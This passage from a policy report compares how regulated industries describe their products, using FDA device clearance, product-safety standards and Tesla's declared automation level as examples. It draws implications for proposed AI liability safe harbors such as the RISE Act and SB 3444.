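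But the form covers only information connected with financial products, and banks now also collect data through websites and apps. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (Xian, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of about 2,070 of the largest US banks and found that 45.3% published more than one. Of those with multiple policies, 55.2% said on the form that they did not share data with third parties for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another policy.

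Both statements could be true, because they may refer to different data, but a customer who reads only the form could still be misled. The banks didn't choose the form's narrow scope, so the discrepancy isn't evidence of strategic drafting. An AI developer could create the same confusion by publishing a short statutory specification beside a longer voluntary one. Xian and colleagues also found banks that used third-party advertising cookies, small files that track people's browsing, without disclosing them in any of their policies.

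## FDA clearance records and the way makers describe medical devices

Medical device makers describe their products to the FDA, which can keep those products off the market. Since 1976 the agency has sorted device types into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, mostly need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate risks, and Class III covers high or poorly understood ones.

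Most Class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly, generally with clinical evidence. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defended clearance as the right approach for most devices and estimated that 98% of devices needing review went through it.

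Makers also have a financial reason to prefer clearance. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost at $24 million for clearance and $75 million for premarket approval.

### How the description decides the route

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the clearance decision as a series of questions:

1. Is there a legally marketed predicate?
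2. Does the new device have the same intended use?
3. Does it have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source?
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
5. Do the maker's methods and data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

If there is no suitable predicate, the intended use is new, or the technology raises different questions, the device automatically goes into Class III. The maker must seek premarket approval or ask the FDA to put the device in a lower class through the De Novo procedure. If the only problem is inadequate data, the maker can reapply with better data.

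A device's intended use is its general purpose. The maker's own words largely determine it, because the statute requires the FDA to base its decision on the labeling the maker proposes. The "indications for use" are more specific and name the disease or condition and the patients. For example, a maker can describe a scalpel as a tool for cutting tissue or for removing a particular type of cancerous cell. New indications don't always create a new intended use, but FDA staff pay particular attention when the indications change from adults to children, from hospital to home, or from performing a function to treating a disease.

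The maker also proposes the predicate. The more the new device differs from the predicate in ways that affect safety or effectiveness, the more evidence the maker needs, so a close match saves work. The maker can cite several predicates that share the new device's intended use. It can't use what the FDA calls a "split predicate", where one device is cited for its intended use and another, with a different use, for its technology.

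Small differences can still accumulate as each new device becomes a predicate for the next. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes this problem and notes that researchers have linked it to failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes. It also records the criticism that "intended use" has no clear definition.

### One heart device, two descriptions

In one example from the FDA's guidance, a few words change the outcome. The agency has cleared a surgical device that ablates, or destroys, heart tissue, and the maker wants to market it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

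| | "Ablates cardiac tissue" | "Treats atrial fibrillation" |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
| What the maker must show | The device ablates tissue as safely and effectively as its predicate | Patients with the condition benefit, and the risks are acceptable |
| Average cost of the route, all devices | $24 million | $75 million |
| Injury suits under state law | Mostly allowed | Many barred |

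To treat atrial fibrillation, a surgeon has to create long lines of damaged tissue in a maze-like pattern, which raises the risk of blocking the heart's normal electrical signals or injuring nearby tissue. The FDA did not have to consider whether such a treatment works when it cleared the predicate device, so it requires a clinical study of patient outcomes.

If the maker keeps the narrower wording, surgeons may still use the device for atrial fibrillation. This is off-label use, which American law generally leaves up to the doctor. It doesn't show that the maker did anything wrong.

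The maker might have chosen the narrower wording because it had tested only tissue ablation, and it might promote the device only for that use. This would be honest narrowing to fit the evidence. It would be evasion if the maker wrote "ablates cardiac tissue" to avoid the clinical study while expecting most of its sales to come from atrial fibrillation and training its salespeople accordingly. The label would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would need sales materials or internal messages to tell them apart.

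If doctors are reasonably likely to use a device for a purpose its label doesn't list, and this could cause harm, the FDA can clear the device "with limitations", such as a warning about that use. The agency seldom rejects a claim of equivalence because the intended use is new. An FDA audit found that this was the reason for only about 10% of equivalence rejections. The share may be low because makers know which intended uses the FDA will accept and describe their devices accordingly, or because the FDA accepts their descriptions too readily.

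### Market access and immunity

The two routes also have different consequences after an injury. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a woman whose pacemaker had failed to sue its maker under state law. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker by comparing it with earlier devices and had not imposed safety requirements specific to its design, so federal law did not displace her claims. Most injury claims involving other cleared devices survived as well.

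*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that ruptured during a heart procedure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and a maker must build an approved device almost exactly as its application specifies. The Supreme Court held that state law could not impose different or additional safety requirements on such devices, which barred many injury claims. Patients can still sue if the maker departed from the federal requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

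Premarket approval is thus the closer parallel to a safe harbor for following a specification. But in premarket approval the FDA decides whether the specification is good enough, and neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 provides for such a check.

The wording that gets the ablation device to market more cheaply also leaves its maker more exposed to injury suits. Clearance records are therefore good evidence of how companies write to gain market access, but much weaker evidence of how they would write to gain immunity. A company that narrows its claims to get clearance might broaden them if doing so brought enough legal protection.

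The protection from *Riegel* seems to matter in practice. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that litigation over approved devices fell after the ruling. If immunity strongly influenced how makers describe their devices, some should have begun claiming broader uses after 2008 to qualify for premarket approval. Galasso and Luo counted lawsuits and new products, not changes in wording, so their results don't test this.

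### Recalls and the choice of predicate

In 2011, after examining the law, its history and the available evidence, a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that the clearance process was not a reliable check on safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it. Rogers cites this conclusion. The committee objected mainly that clearance compares new devices with older ones, many of which nobody had systematically assessed for safety. It considered the available data too poor to determine whether cleared devices were generally unsafe.

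Later researchers have mostly used recalls, in which a company removes or corrects a product already on the market. "Class I" refers to the most serious kind of recall but the least risky kind of device.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Newer devices that had used recalled devices as predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices in a matched comparison group (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

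Another 2023 study in the same medical journal, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. Of these, 11.4% had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. The chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for the 0.8% of devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none. Devices that cited more predicates also had somewhat more recalls, while those whose newest predicate was older had somewhat fewer.

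These results show that problems often recur from one device to the next, but they don't show that makers chose weak predicates to get weak products cleared. A company fixing a faulty product may have good reason to cite the recalled version because it is probably the closest match. Some types of device are also harder to make safely than others. Still, the law allows a maker to cite a predicate with a Class I recall, so an accurate finding of equivalence doesn't necessarily mean that a device is safe. The FDA has since drafted guidance recommending four practices for choosing predicates, without proposing to change the legal standard.

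Public records may also contain too little for an outsider to check a claim of equivalence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for evidence behind 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two predated the 1976 law, and six had no summary in the FDA's database, although the law requires one. The other three had summaries that mentioned laboratory tests without giving details or results, and none of these summaries contained clinical data.

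*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that, for 2008 to 2017, devices approved through the more demanding route were more likely to be recalled than cleared devices. Nine years after authorization, the estimated probability of a recall was 32.0% for approved devices and 12.6% for cleared ones. Approved devices are generally more dangerous when they fail, so the comparison doesn't show that better evidence makes products worse.

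Comparing approved devices with one another avoids part of this problem. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices approved from 2014 to 2023, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation*. Most observable features of the devices and the studies behind them were not significantly associated with later recalls. The researchers concluded that review before sale can't predict safety well enough on its own, and called for stronger monitoring afterwards. Their conclusion is relevant to SB 3444 because the bill's adherence condition ends when the developer releases the model.

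Recall rates also vary with the kind of product. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that companies had recalled 6.2% of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023. Only 11 devices had a Class I recall. A researcher who compared makers' descriptions without accounting for device type could easily attribute differences between products to drafting.

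### Lighter review and stronger liability

Rogers provides some of the best evidence that less regulation can accompany greater safety. The FDA sometimes moves an entire type of device into a lower regulatory class. Rogers used FDA records, patents and insurance claims to compare these types with similar ones that were not moved.

The FDA moved twelve of the device types, including soft contact lenses and digital mammography systems, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patent filings and device submissions rose by 140% to 315%, depending on the measure and comparison group. The number of companies entering these markets for the first time rose by 600%, but from a base of about one company per device type every ten years. Serious injuries and deaths did not change consistently, although Rogers' preferred comparison suggested a rise in hospitalizations. Fiedler's *Comments on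 "Regulating the Innovators"* described the safety results for these moves in an earlier version of the study as mixed and somewhat noisy.

The results were more striking for moves from Class II to Class I, after which reported hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison groups. Deaths also appeared to fall, though from a base of only 0.2 a year per device type. The chance that a device type had at least one new patent emphasizing safety roughly doubled.

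Rogers attributes much of the improvement to liability. When the FDA stopped reviewing these devices, their makers could no longer defend themselves by citing compliance with its requirements. Large companies, which have more to lose in court than those that could escape through bankruptcy, improved more. In a 2015 round of deregulation, makers had no such protection to lose, and Rogers found no improvement in safety.

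If that explanation is correct, it is evidence against giving companies immunity for complying with regulations. But Rogers dates the main round of deregulation to 1998, two years after *Lohr* had weakened the protection for Class II devices. Losing that protection could explain the results only if many makers still had some in 1998, perhaps because courts took time to apply the ruling.

The result is also limited in scope. The FDA selected device types with relatively few reported injuries, and Rogers studied established products with largely understood faults. The estimated effect of moving from Class II to Class I on the severity of reported events became favorable only for device types about 63 years old. Rogers estimated the effect of legal protection on safety but did not examine how makers described their products, so the study does not show how that protection affects specifications.

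In a 2024 study, Galasso and Luo found both drawbacks and benefits in mass litigation, in which courts group many similar claims together. While a company faced such litigation over one type of device, typically for about seven years, its yearly chance of submitting a new product of that type fell by about 40%. Submissions of its other types of device did not decline, its patenting did not slow, and submissions of the affected type recovered after the cases ended. Devices introduced during and after litigation were less likely to be involved in reported deaths and injuries.

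Legal caution may explain part of the delay. A redesign can help injured people argue that the original was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. A developer deciding whether to strengthen a published safeguard after an accident could have the same worry.

The strongest evidence here for limiting liability concerns suppliers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a sudden rise in the liability risk of companies that sold polymers to implant makers. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. Large suppliers had withdrawn from the market because their possible losses far exceeded their profits. A company that supplies an AI model to many specialized businesses could withdraw for a similar reason. But a 2017 study by the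 same researchers provides evidence against limiting liability. It found that device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to want safer equipment.

The 2024 study also provides evidence on whether disclosing risks publicly leads to lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices file summary reports of injuries and malfunctions, which it kept out of its public database. The program received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but additional hidden reports had no such effect. Industry accounts describe lawyers searching the public database for possible cases.

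This supports Ramakrishnan's concern that a company's record of dangers can be used against it. It doesn't follow that immunity is the best remedy. Hiding the reports spared companies some lawsuits, but it also kept doctors and patients from learning about the problems.

### Software whose stated purpose takes it outside review

A maker of health software can sometimes avoid both routes by describing its product as something other than a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a device, as long as the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules against many other low-risk wellness products.

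Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued in January, whether a product counts as a wellness product or a medical device depends partly on what its maker claims. A wristband that uses light to estimate blood pressure can qualify as a wellness product if the maker has validated the readings and offers it for tracking "activity and recovery", but the same band is a medical device if the maker offers it for detecting high blood pressure. Similarly, the policy can cover an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise if the maker claims it "may help living well with anxiety", but not if the maker claims it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

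For claims that mention a disease, one item on the FDA's checklist is whether the maker has used the phrase "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with". A simple count of vague words would mark down the "may" in these phrases, even though the regulator calls for it.

A wellness product's advertising, instructions and on-screen content must all stay within its stated purpose, and the product itself must be low-risk. A glucose monitor with tiny needles does not qualify, even if its maker markets it only for nutrition and warns people with diabetes not to use it, because the needles pierce the skin. These conditions make evasion harder, but the FDA does not plan to examine low-risk wellness products individually to see whether they are devices. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) also warns that ambiguities in the new policy may make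 it difficult to apply.

Software that advises doctors can qualify for a separate exclusion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarizes the conditions, one of which rules out software meant to analyze medical images. Another, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), requires that the software be meant to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

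Suppose two companies sell the same program for suggesting antibiotics. One shows the patient's test results and the guideline behind each suggestion, and tells doctors to check them. The other shows only the name of a drug and promises that doctors won't need to check it. Only the first company has a good case for the exclusion. To qualify, a company has to change what the program shows doctors as well as the label, so this condition is harder to meet through wording alone. A busy doctor may still accept every suggestion without looking at the reasons. The RISE Act relies on professional judgment in much the same way.

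The FDA's interpretation of these conditions has also changed. Critics of its 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added limits Congress had not written and discouraged useful software. The agency replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, the same day it revised the wellness policy. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Commissioner Makary presented both revisions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. The FDA had not asked for public comment beforehand, which the paper calls unusual for changes of this size.

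A company that stays outside FDA review can sell its product but does not get the immunity that came with approval in *Riegel*. The purpose it states for the product is therefore further evidence about avoiding the cost and delay of review. The company could also be narrowing that purpose honestly, since many wellness products are only wellness products.

### Changes specified in advance

Makers of AI devices that go through FDA review may want to retrain or adjust them after they go on sale, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress authorized predetermined change control plans, in which a maker specifies in advance the changes it may make. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the original submission, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

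The FDA asks that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might let the maker retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that it still detects at least 95% of cases in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The maker could not use this plan to release an update that detected only 93% of cases, or to start selling the program for diagnosing pneumonia.

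This arrangement rewards makers for writing their own specifications and gives them a reason to write broadly, because a plan that covers more changes lets them avoid more new submissions. A vague plan is unlikely to help, since the FDA needs enough detail to judge the changes before it accepts them. SB 3444 would have created the opposite incentive, because no agency would have had to approve a developer's protocol.

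Congress also limited how such changes can affect later devices. A maker that cites a device with a change plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not with a version altered under the plan. This prevents makers from basing new claims of equivalence on unreviewed changes.

Recalls of AI devices give some reason to want good testing before and after release. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43, or 4.8%. Half of those recalls came within about 1.2 years of authorization. Makers had reported clinical performance studies for only 13 of the 43. Many of the 903 devices were still fairly new, so the share recalled may grow.

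## Case studies of product-safety standards and automated driving

The FDA at least reads the descriptions that device makers submit, but for many other products no agency reviews the design before sale. Their makers rely on standards that industry committees write or on descriptions they write themselves. A case study can trace who chose the wording and what happened next, which recall statistics can't. But people usually study a standard because something went wrong with it, so a few cases can't show how often industry drafting fails.

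### How courts treat a product that met the standard

In most American states, a manufacturer can tell the jury that it complied with a safety regulation, but the jury can still find the product defective. Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, takes this position. It also treats a product that violates a safety regulation as defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, likewise explains that a jury can consider compliance but that compliance does not rule out negligence. A regulation is therefore a minimum, since the regulator may have written it years earlier and a careful company might have done more.

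Section 4 covers statutes and regulations, but most courts also let makers cite voluntary standards, usually as evidence of what the industry considers normal. Pennsylvania courts, however, keep evidence of compliance from the jury in strict liability cases about a product's design. Texas gives a maker that met a mandatory federal standard a presumption that it is not liable, which the injured person can rebut by showing that the standard was inadequate.

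Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the main exception. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and argued in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that the missing airbag made the car defective. The federal regulation at the time let carmakers choose among several kinds of automatic restraint and phased them in. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a state jury could not in effect require airbags, because regulators had deliberately sought a mix of devices. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over a lap-only seat belt because preserving the carmaker's choice was not one of the regulation's important aims, even though the regulation permitted that belt.

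Geistfeld (2023) argues that preemption and the ordinary rules on compliance both depend on whether the statute or regulation rests on a policy decision relevant to the injury claim. A safety document that an AI developer writes for itself contains no public decision about how much risk is acceptable, so on this reasoning courts would have little reason to defer to it unless a statute required them to. SB 3444 would have required this. For the disasters it covered, a developer that followed its own protocol would have received more protection than a carmaker usually gets for obeying a federal regulation.

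### Europe's presumption, and a maker that ignored its own declaration

European product law gives standards more weight, but for a different purpose. EU legislation sets broad requirements for products such as toys and machinery, and the European Commission asks standards bodies to turn them into detailed technical standards. Industry engineers do much of the drafting. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that products conforming to it meet the legal requirements it covers. A toy maker may use another design, but must then show by other means that the toy meets those requirements.

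This presumption of conformity helps the toy reach the market but does not protect the maker if the toy injures a child. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a maker could escape liability if obeying mandatory rules had caused the defect, but following a voluntary standard was not enough. A new directive, which applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. It also requires courts to presume a defect when a product fails to meet mandatory safety requirements designed to prevent the injury in question.

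In Europe's best-known failure of product certification, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) declared that it filled its breast implants with an approved medical-grade silicone gel, but it filled many of them with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. The failure had little to do with how the safety specification was worded. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants.

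The German certifier TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design file and quality system. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's highest court, it visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. A patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to test products or make surprise visits, although they had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. French inspectors found the unapproved gel in 2010, and a French court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

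The PIP case was a failure of conformance. PIP had declared a specific, acceptable material, so neither clearer wording nor a minimum content rule would have helped. An auditor who compared an AI developer's testing plan only with the developer's own paperwork might likewise miss tests that the developer never ran. EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make some unannounced visits.

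### Table saws and the missing brake

The operator of a table saw pushes wood into a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has authority over these saws but has never issued a safety standard for them. In 2017, emergency departments treated about 26,500 blade injuries, including some 2,800 amputations, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023).

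Saw manufacturers follow a voluntary standard that Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing and standards organization, first published in 1971. UL submits changes to a vote by a panel of manufacturers, users, testing bodies and others. The customary American criterion is that no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a panel for a safety standard. Since 2010, the standard has required new saws to have a modular guard, a removable cover attached to a curved plate behind the blade. The plate keeps the cut wood from pinching the blade and making the operator lose control.

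The inventor Stephen Gass instead designed a saw that detects the electrical properties of skin when a finger touches the blade, then stops the blade and drops it below the table. Gass and others petitioned CPSC in 2003 to require technology of this kind, and his company, SawStop, has sold saws with it since 2004.

UL's panel voted on the idea in 2015 and again in 2016. Under the proposals, a saw could cut no deeper than 4 mm into a probe that imitated a finger and moved at one meter per second. That depth is roughly the boundary between a simple wound and a complicated one. CPSC's staff supported both proposals, but both failed. In the agency's tests, SawStop and Bosch saws met the limit, with cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 mm. In 2017 UL published the test as a recommended practice, which manufacturers did not have to follow.

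CPSC's account doesn't break down the votes, so it doesn't show whether manufacturers blocked the proposals. SawStop sued manufacturers under antitrust law in 2014, alleging that they had kept its technology out of the standard for years. In 2015, a federal appeals court let a group-boycott claim proceed but upheld the dismissal of the claims about standards.

Manufacturers had a reason to resist besides the cost of the brake, since a competitor, SawStop, held the patents. When Bosch released its own version, SawStop persuaded a federal trade agency to bar its import in 2017. A manufacturer could reasonably refuse to vote for a standard that would leave it dependent on a rival's license, though refusing would also have kept its saws cheap.

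#### What the injury data showed

The guard did not visibly reduce injuries. CPSC estimated that emergency departments treated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021. The rate per 10,000 saws in use went from 34.7 to 29.9. Neither measure showed a statistically significant trend.

This evidence against the guard is weaker than it looks because some saws last for more than 20 years, so many people were still using older models, and the analysis did not adjust for changes in how much people used their saws. A separate CPSC study of injuries in 2017 suggested that saws with the new guard might be somewhat safer. But users can remove the guard. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, analyzed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015. About 35% involved saws that came with modular guards, and more than half of those users had taken the guard off before the accident.

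#### In court and at the agency

UL's standard did not settle injury suits. Carlos Osorio, who badly injured a hand on a Ryobi saw, argued that the design was defective because it lacked a skin-sensing brake. Although the standard did not require one, a jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. In another case against Ryobi, the jury sided with the company, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because Ryobi's lawyers had made improper arguments. These results fit Section 4's approach, which lets the jury judge the product itself and not only whether it meets the standard.

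The voluntary standard had more influence on the regulator. By law, CPSC can issue a mandatory rule where industry has adopted a voluntary standard only if it finds that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk enough or that companies are unlikely to follow it. An industry can therefore hold off regulation with a standard that is good enough, or that takes a long time to prove inadequate.

CPSC proposed a table saw rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. It would have limited the test cut to 3.5 mm. The agency expected it to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. Commissioner Peter Feldman cast the only vote against the 2023 version. In a dissent published with the decision, he objected that the petitioner held more than 100 patents on the technology and that the agency might create a monopoly. Power Tool Institute's *Facts About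 CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* raised the same concern, noting that SawStop had sued another maker, Felder, whose system CPSC had cited as an alternative.

By 2025 Feldman was the agency's acting chairman. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* listed the saw rule among the proposals to abandon, and the formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on September 29. To regulate the saws in future, CPSC must publish a new proposal. The National Consumers League opposed the withdrawal, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*, and put the cost of blade injuries to society at more than $4 billion a year.

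The voluntary standard for table saws is precise, and manufacturers can prove that they meet it, but it is weak because of what it leaves out. In that respect it resembles a narrow specification, although patents explain the omission at least as well as fear of liability does.

### A strong standard from an industry committee

The same law worked much better for infant walkers, wheeled seats that let babies push themselves around. Many babies rolled down stairs in them. CPSC began considering a mandatory rule in 1994, and a committee that included manufacturers then strengthened the voluntary standard of ASTM, another standards organization. From 1997 the standard required a walker either to be too wide for an ordinary doorway or to stop when a wheel went over the edge of a step. In 2002 CPSC ended its rulemaking because it judged the voluntary standard adequate.

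Sims and colleagues estimated in *Pediatrics* in 2018 that infant walker injuries treated in emergency departments fell by 84.5% between 1990 and 2003, and that those from falls down stairs dropped by 91%. Some of the decline had other causes, such as publicity about the danger and the arrival of stationary play seats. After a mandatory federal standard took effect in 2010, average annual injuries fell by a further 22.7%.

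Differences between the products may help explain why the walker committee did so much better. A walker that brakes at the edge of a stair protects a baby even if the parents have never thought about stairs, while a woodworker can unscrew a saw's guard in a minute. Walker makers could also comply by widening the base, without using a competitor's patent. Both committees faced the threat of regulation, so that threat can't explain the difference by itself. It may still have been necessary, since the walker committee acted after CPSC had started work on a rule.

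### Declaring a level of automation

Saw and walker makers helped write shared standards, but a company that sells automated driving describes its own system, and that description determines which laws apply. Of these cases, automated driving is therefore the closest parallel to an AI developer's self-declared specification.

The usual terms for automated driving come from standard J3016, in which SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels from 0 to 5. The important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3.

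| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | California permit for autonomous vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly and take over at any time | Not required |
| 3 | Drives under stated conditions | Take over when the system requests it | Required |
| 4 | Drives under stated conditions and brings itself to a safe stop | Nothing, within those conditions | Required |
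| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing | Required |

The maker also states the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. A domain might be limited to mapped streets in one city, at speeds below 40 miles per hour and without snow.

J3016 assigns a level according to the maker's design intent and states that no set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level. Two companies could therefore have identical software that handles nearly every trip without help, yet declare different levels. One could declare Level 2 because it designed its car for an attentive driver, while the other declares Level 4 because it designed its car to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Only the second would need a California permit, even though the cars would behave identically for some miles.

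### Tesla's letters to California

Tesla sells a driving system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). In October 2020, it released a test version for city streets to a small group of drivers. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, asked what the system was. Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, answered in a series of letters. Carscoops quotes a December letter in which he denied that either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, was autonomous. The finished city-streets feature would "continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature", according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms To California DMV That The Full Self-Driving Beta Will Never*. Tesla planned to develop autonomous features later.

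Electrek pointed out that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling the public to expect Level 5 by the end of the year. DMV officials raised this on a call with Tesla in March 2021. According to their memo, released in California DMV (2021), Tesla's CJ Moore replied that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality". Tesla described itself as "firmly in L2", and Moore said the system would need to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention to move to a higher level.

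Outsiders can seldom compare a company's legal description with what its technical staff say. Here the two agreed, so the Level 2 label looks like an accurate account of what the system could do. At the time of the call, 824 cars were in the trial, 71 of them driven by people who did not work for Tesla, and the company was about to double the number. The label was also useful to Tesla because it did not need the permit, trained test drivers, or reports to the DMV on collisions and driver takeovers that testing a Level 3 system on those streets would have required. In a follow-up letter, the DMV noted Tesla's commitment to seek a permit if it developed features at Level 3 or above, and urged the company to explain the system's limits clearly to the public.

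The Level 2 label has since affected what taxi services must report. Tesla runs a ride service in California with a driver at the wheel. Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla's Robotaxis Are More Like a Limo* reports that Tesla does not have to give the state utilities commission the detailed data that Waymo and Zoox must provide, such as miles traveled and cars stuck for more than two minutes, because Tesla's cars are at Level 2. In a filing with the commission, Tesla (2026) supported keeping Level 2 vehicles outside the autonomous vehicle programs because California's vehicle code does not class them as autonomous.

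One sensible argument for Tesla's position is that a human driver is responsible for a Level 2 car, and a rule that discouraged driver assistance might lead to more deaths. According to the same filing, a driver's chance of an accident is one-seventh of the usual level when FSD is engaged. But drivers can turn FSD off, or decline to turn it on, where driving is hard, so the figure doesn't measure how much safer the system itself makes them.

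#### What regulators did next

In December 2021, Senator Gonzalez, chair of the California Senate's transportation committee, asked the DMV whether Tesla's FSD trials endangered the public (Gonzalez, 2021). The DMV replied that it was reconsidering whether its autonomous vehicle rules should cover the system. According to Teslarati, the DMV cited recent software updates, videos of dangerous use and open federal investigations. Gonzalez then sponsored a 2022 law against marketing a driver-assistance feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think it was autonomous.

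The DMV's main action concerned advertising too. Tesla's website had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025, after a five-day hearing before an administrative law judge, the department ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) explains that the cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla published the advertisements and still could not. Tesla had stressed the same fact in its letters. The judge also found that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports.

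Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. By February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, which avoided a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla also sued to overturn the false advertising ruling, complaining that the state had unfairly portrayed it as a fraud (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). In Europe, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections, Lambert reported in October (2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

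None of this changed the level Tesla declared. Tesla gave regulators a narrow description and customers a broad one, and the authorities penalized it for the broad one. An AI developer could do the same under the RISE Act by listing few appropriate uses in its documentation for professionals and advertising many more. Laws against deceptive marketing might cover the mismatch, but enforcement can be slow. California's ruling came more than four years after the advertisements, and Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that an appeals court threw out an order allowing Californian customers to sue as a class.

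Tesla has faced other kinds of scrutiny despite the Level 2 label. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, has investigated FSD for possible defects, even though it accepted the classification and called FSD a "partial automation system" in a 2024 information request. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, although the driver was also at fault. A safe harbor for following one's own specification could have blocked a suit like that one.

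California has also tried to rely less on what manufacturers say about their vehicles. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), a draft of new rules, would cover test vehicles designed with the goal of operating at Levels 3 to 5 as well as those already capable of it, so a company could not avoid the rules simply because its system was unfinished. The next draft, California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), would let the department judge a vehicle's level from any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media.

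Tesla now plans to let some customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only within fixed zones as part of its Robotaxi fleet, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). That would be a higher level of automation in a narrow operational design domain, and in California it would require permits that Tesla has not needed under the Level 2 label.

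### Voluntary safety self-assessments

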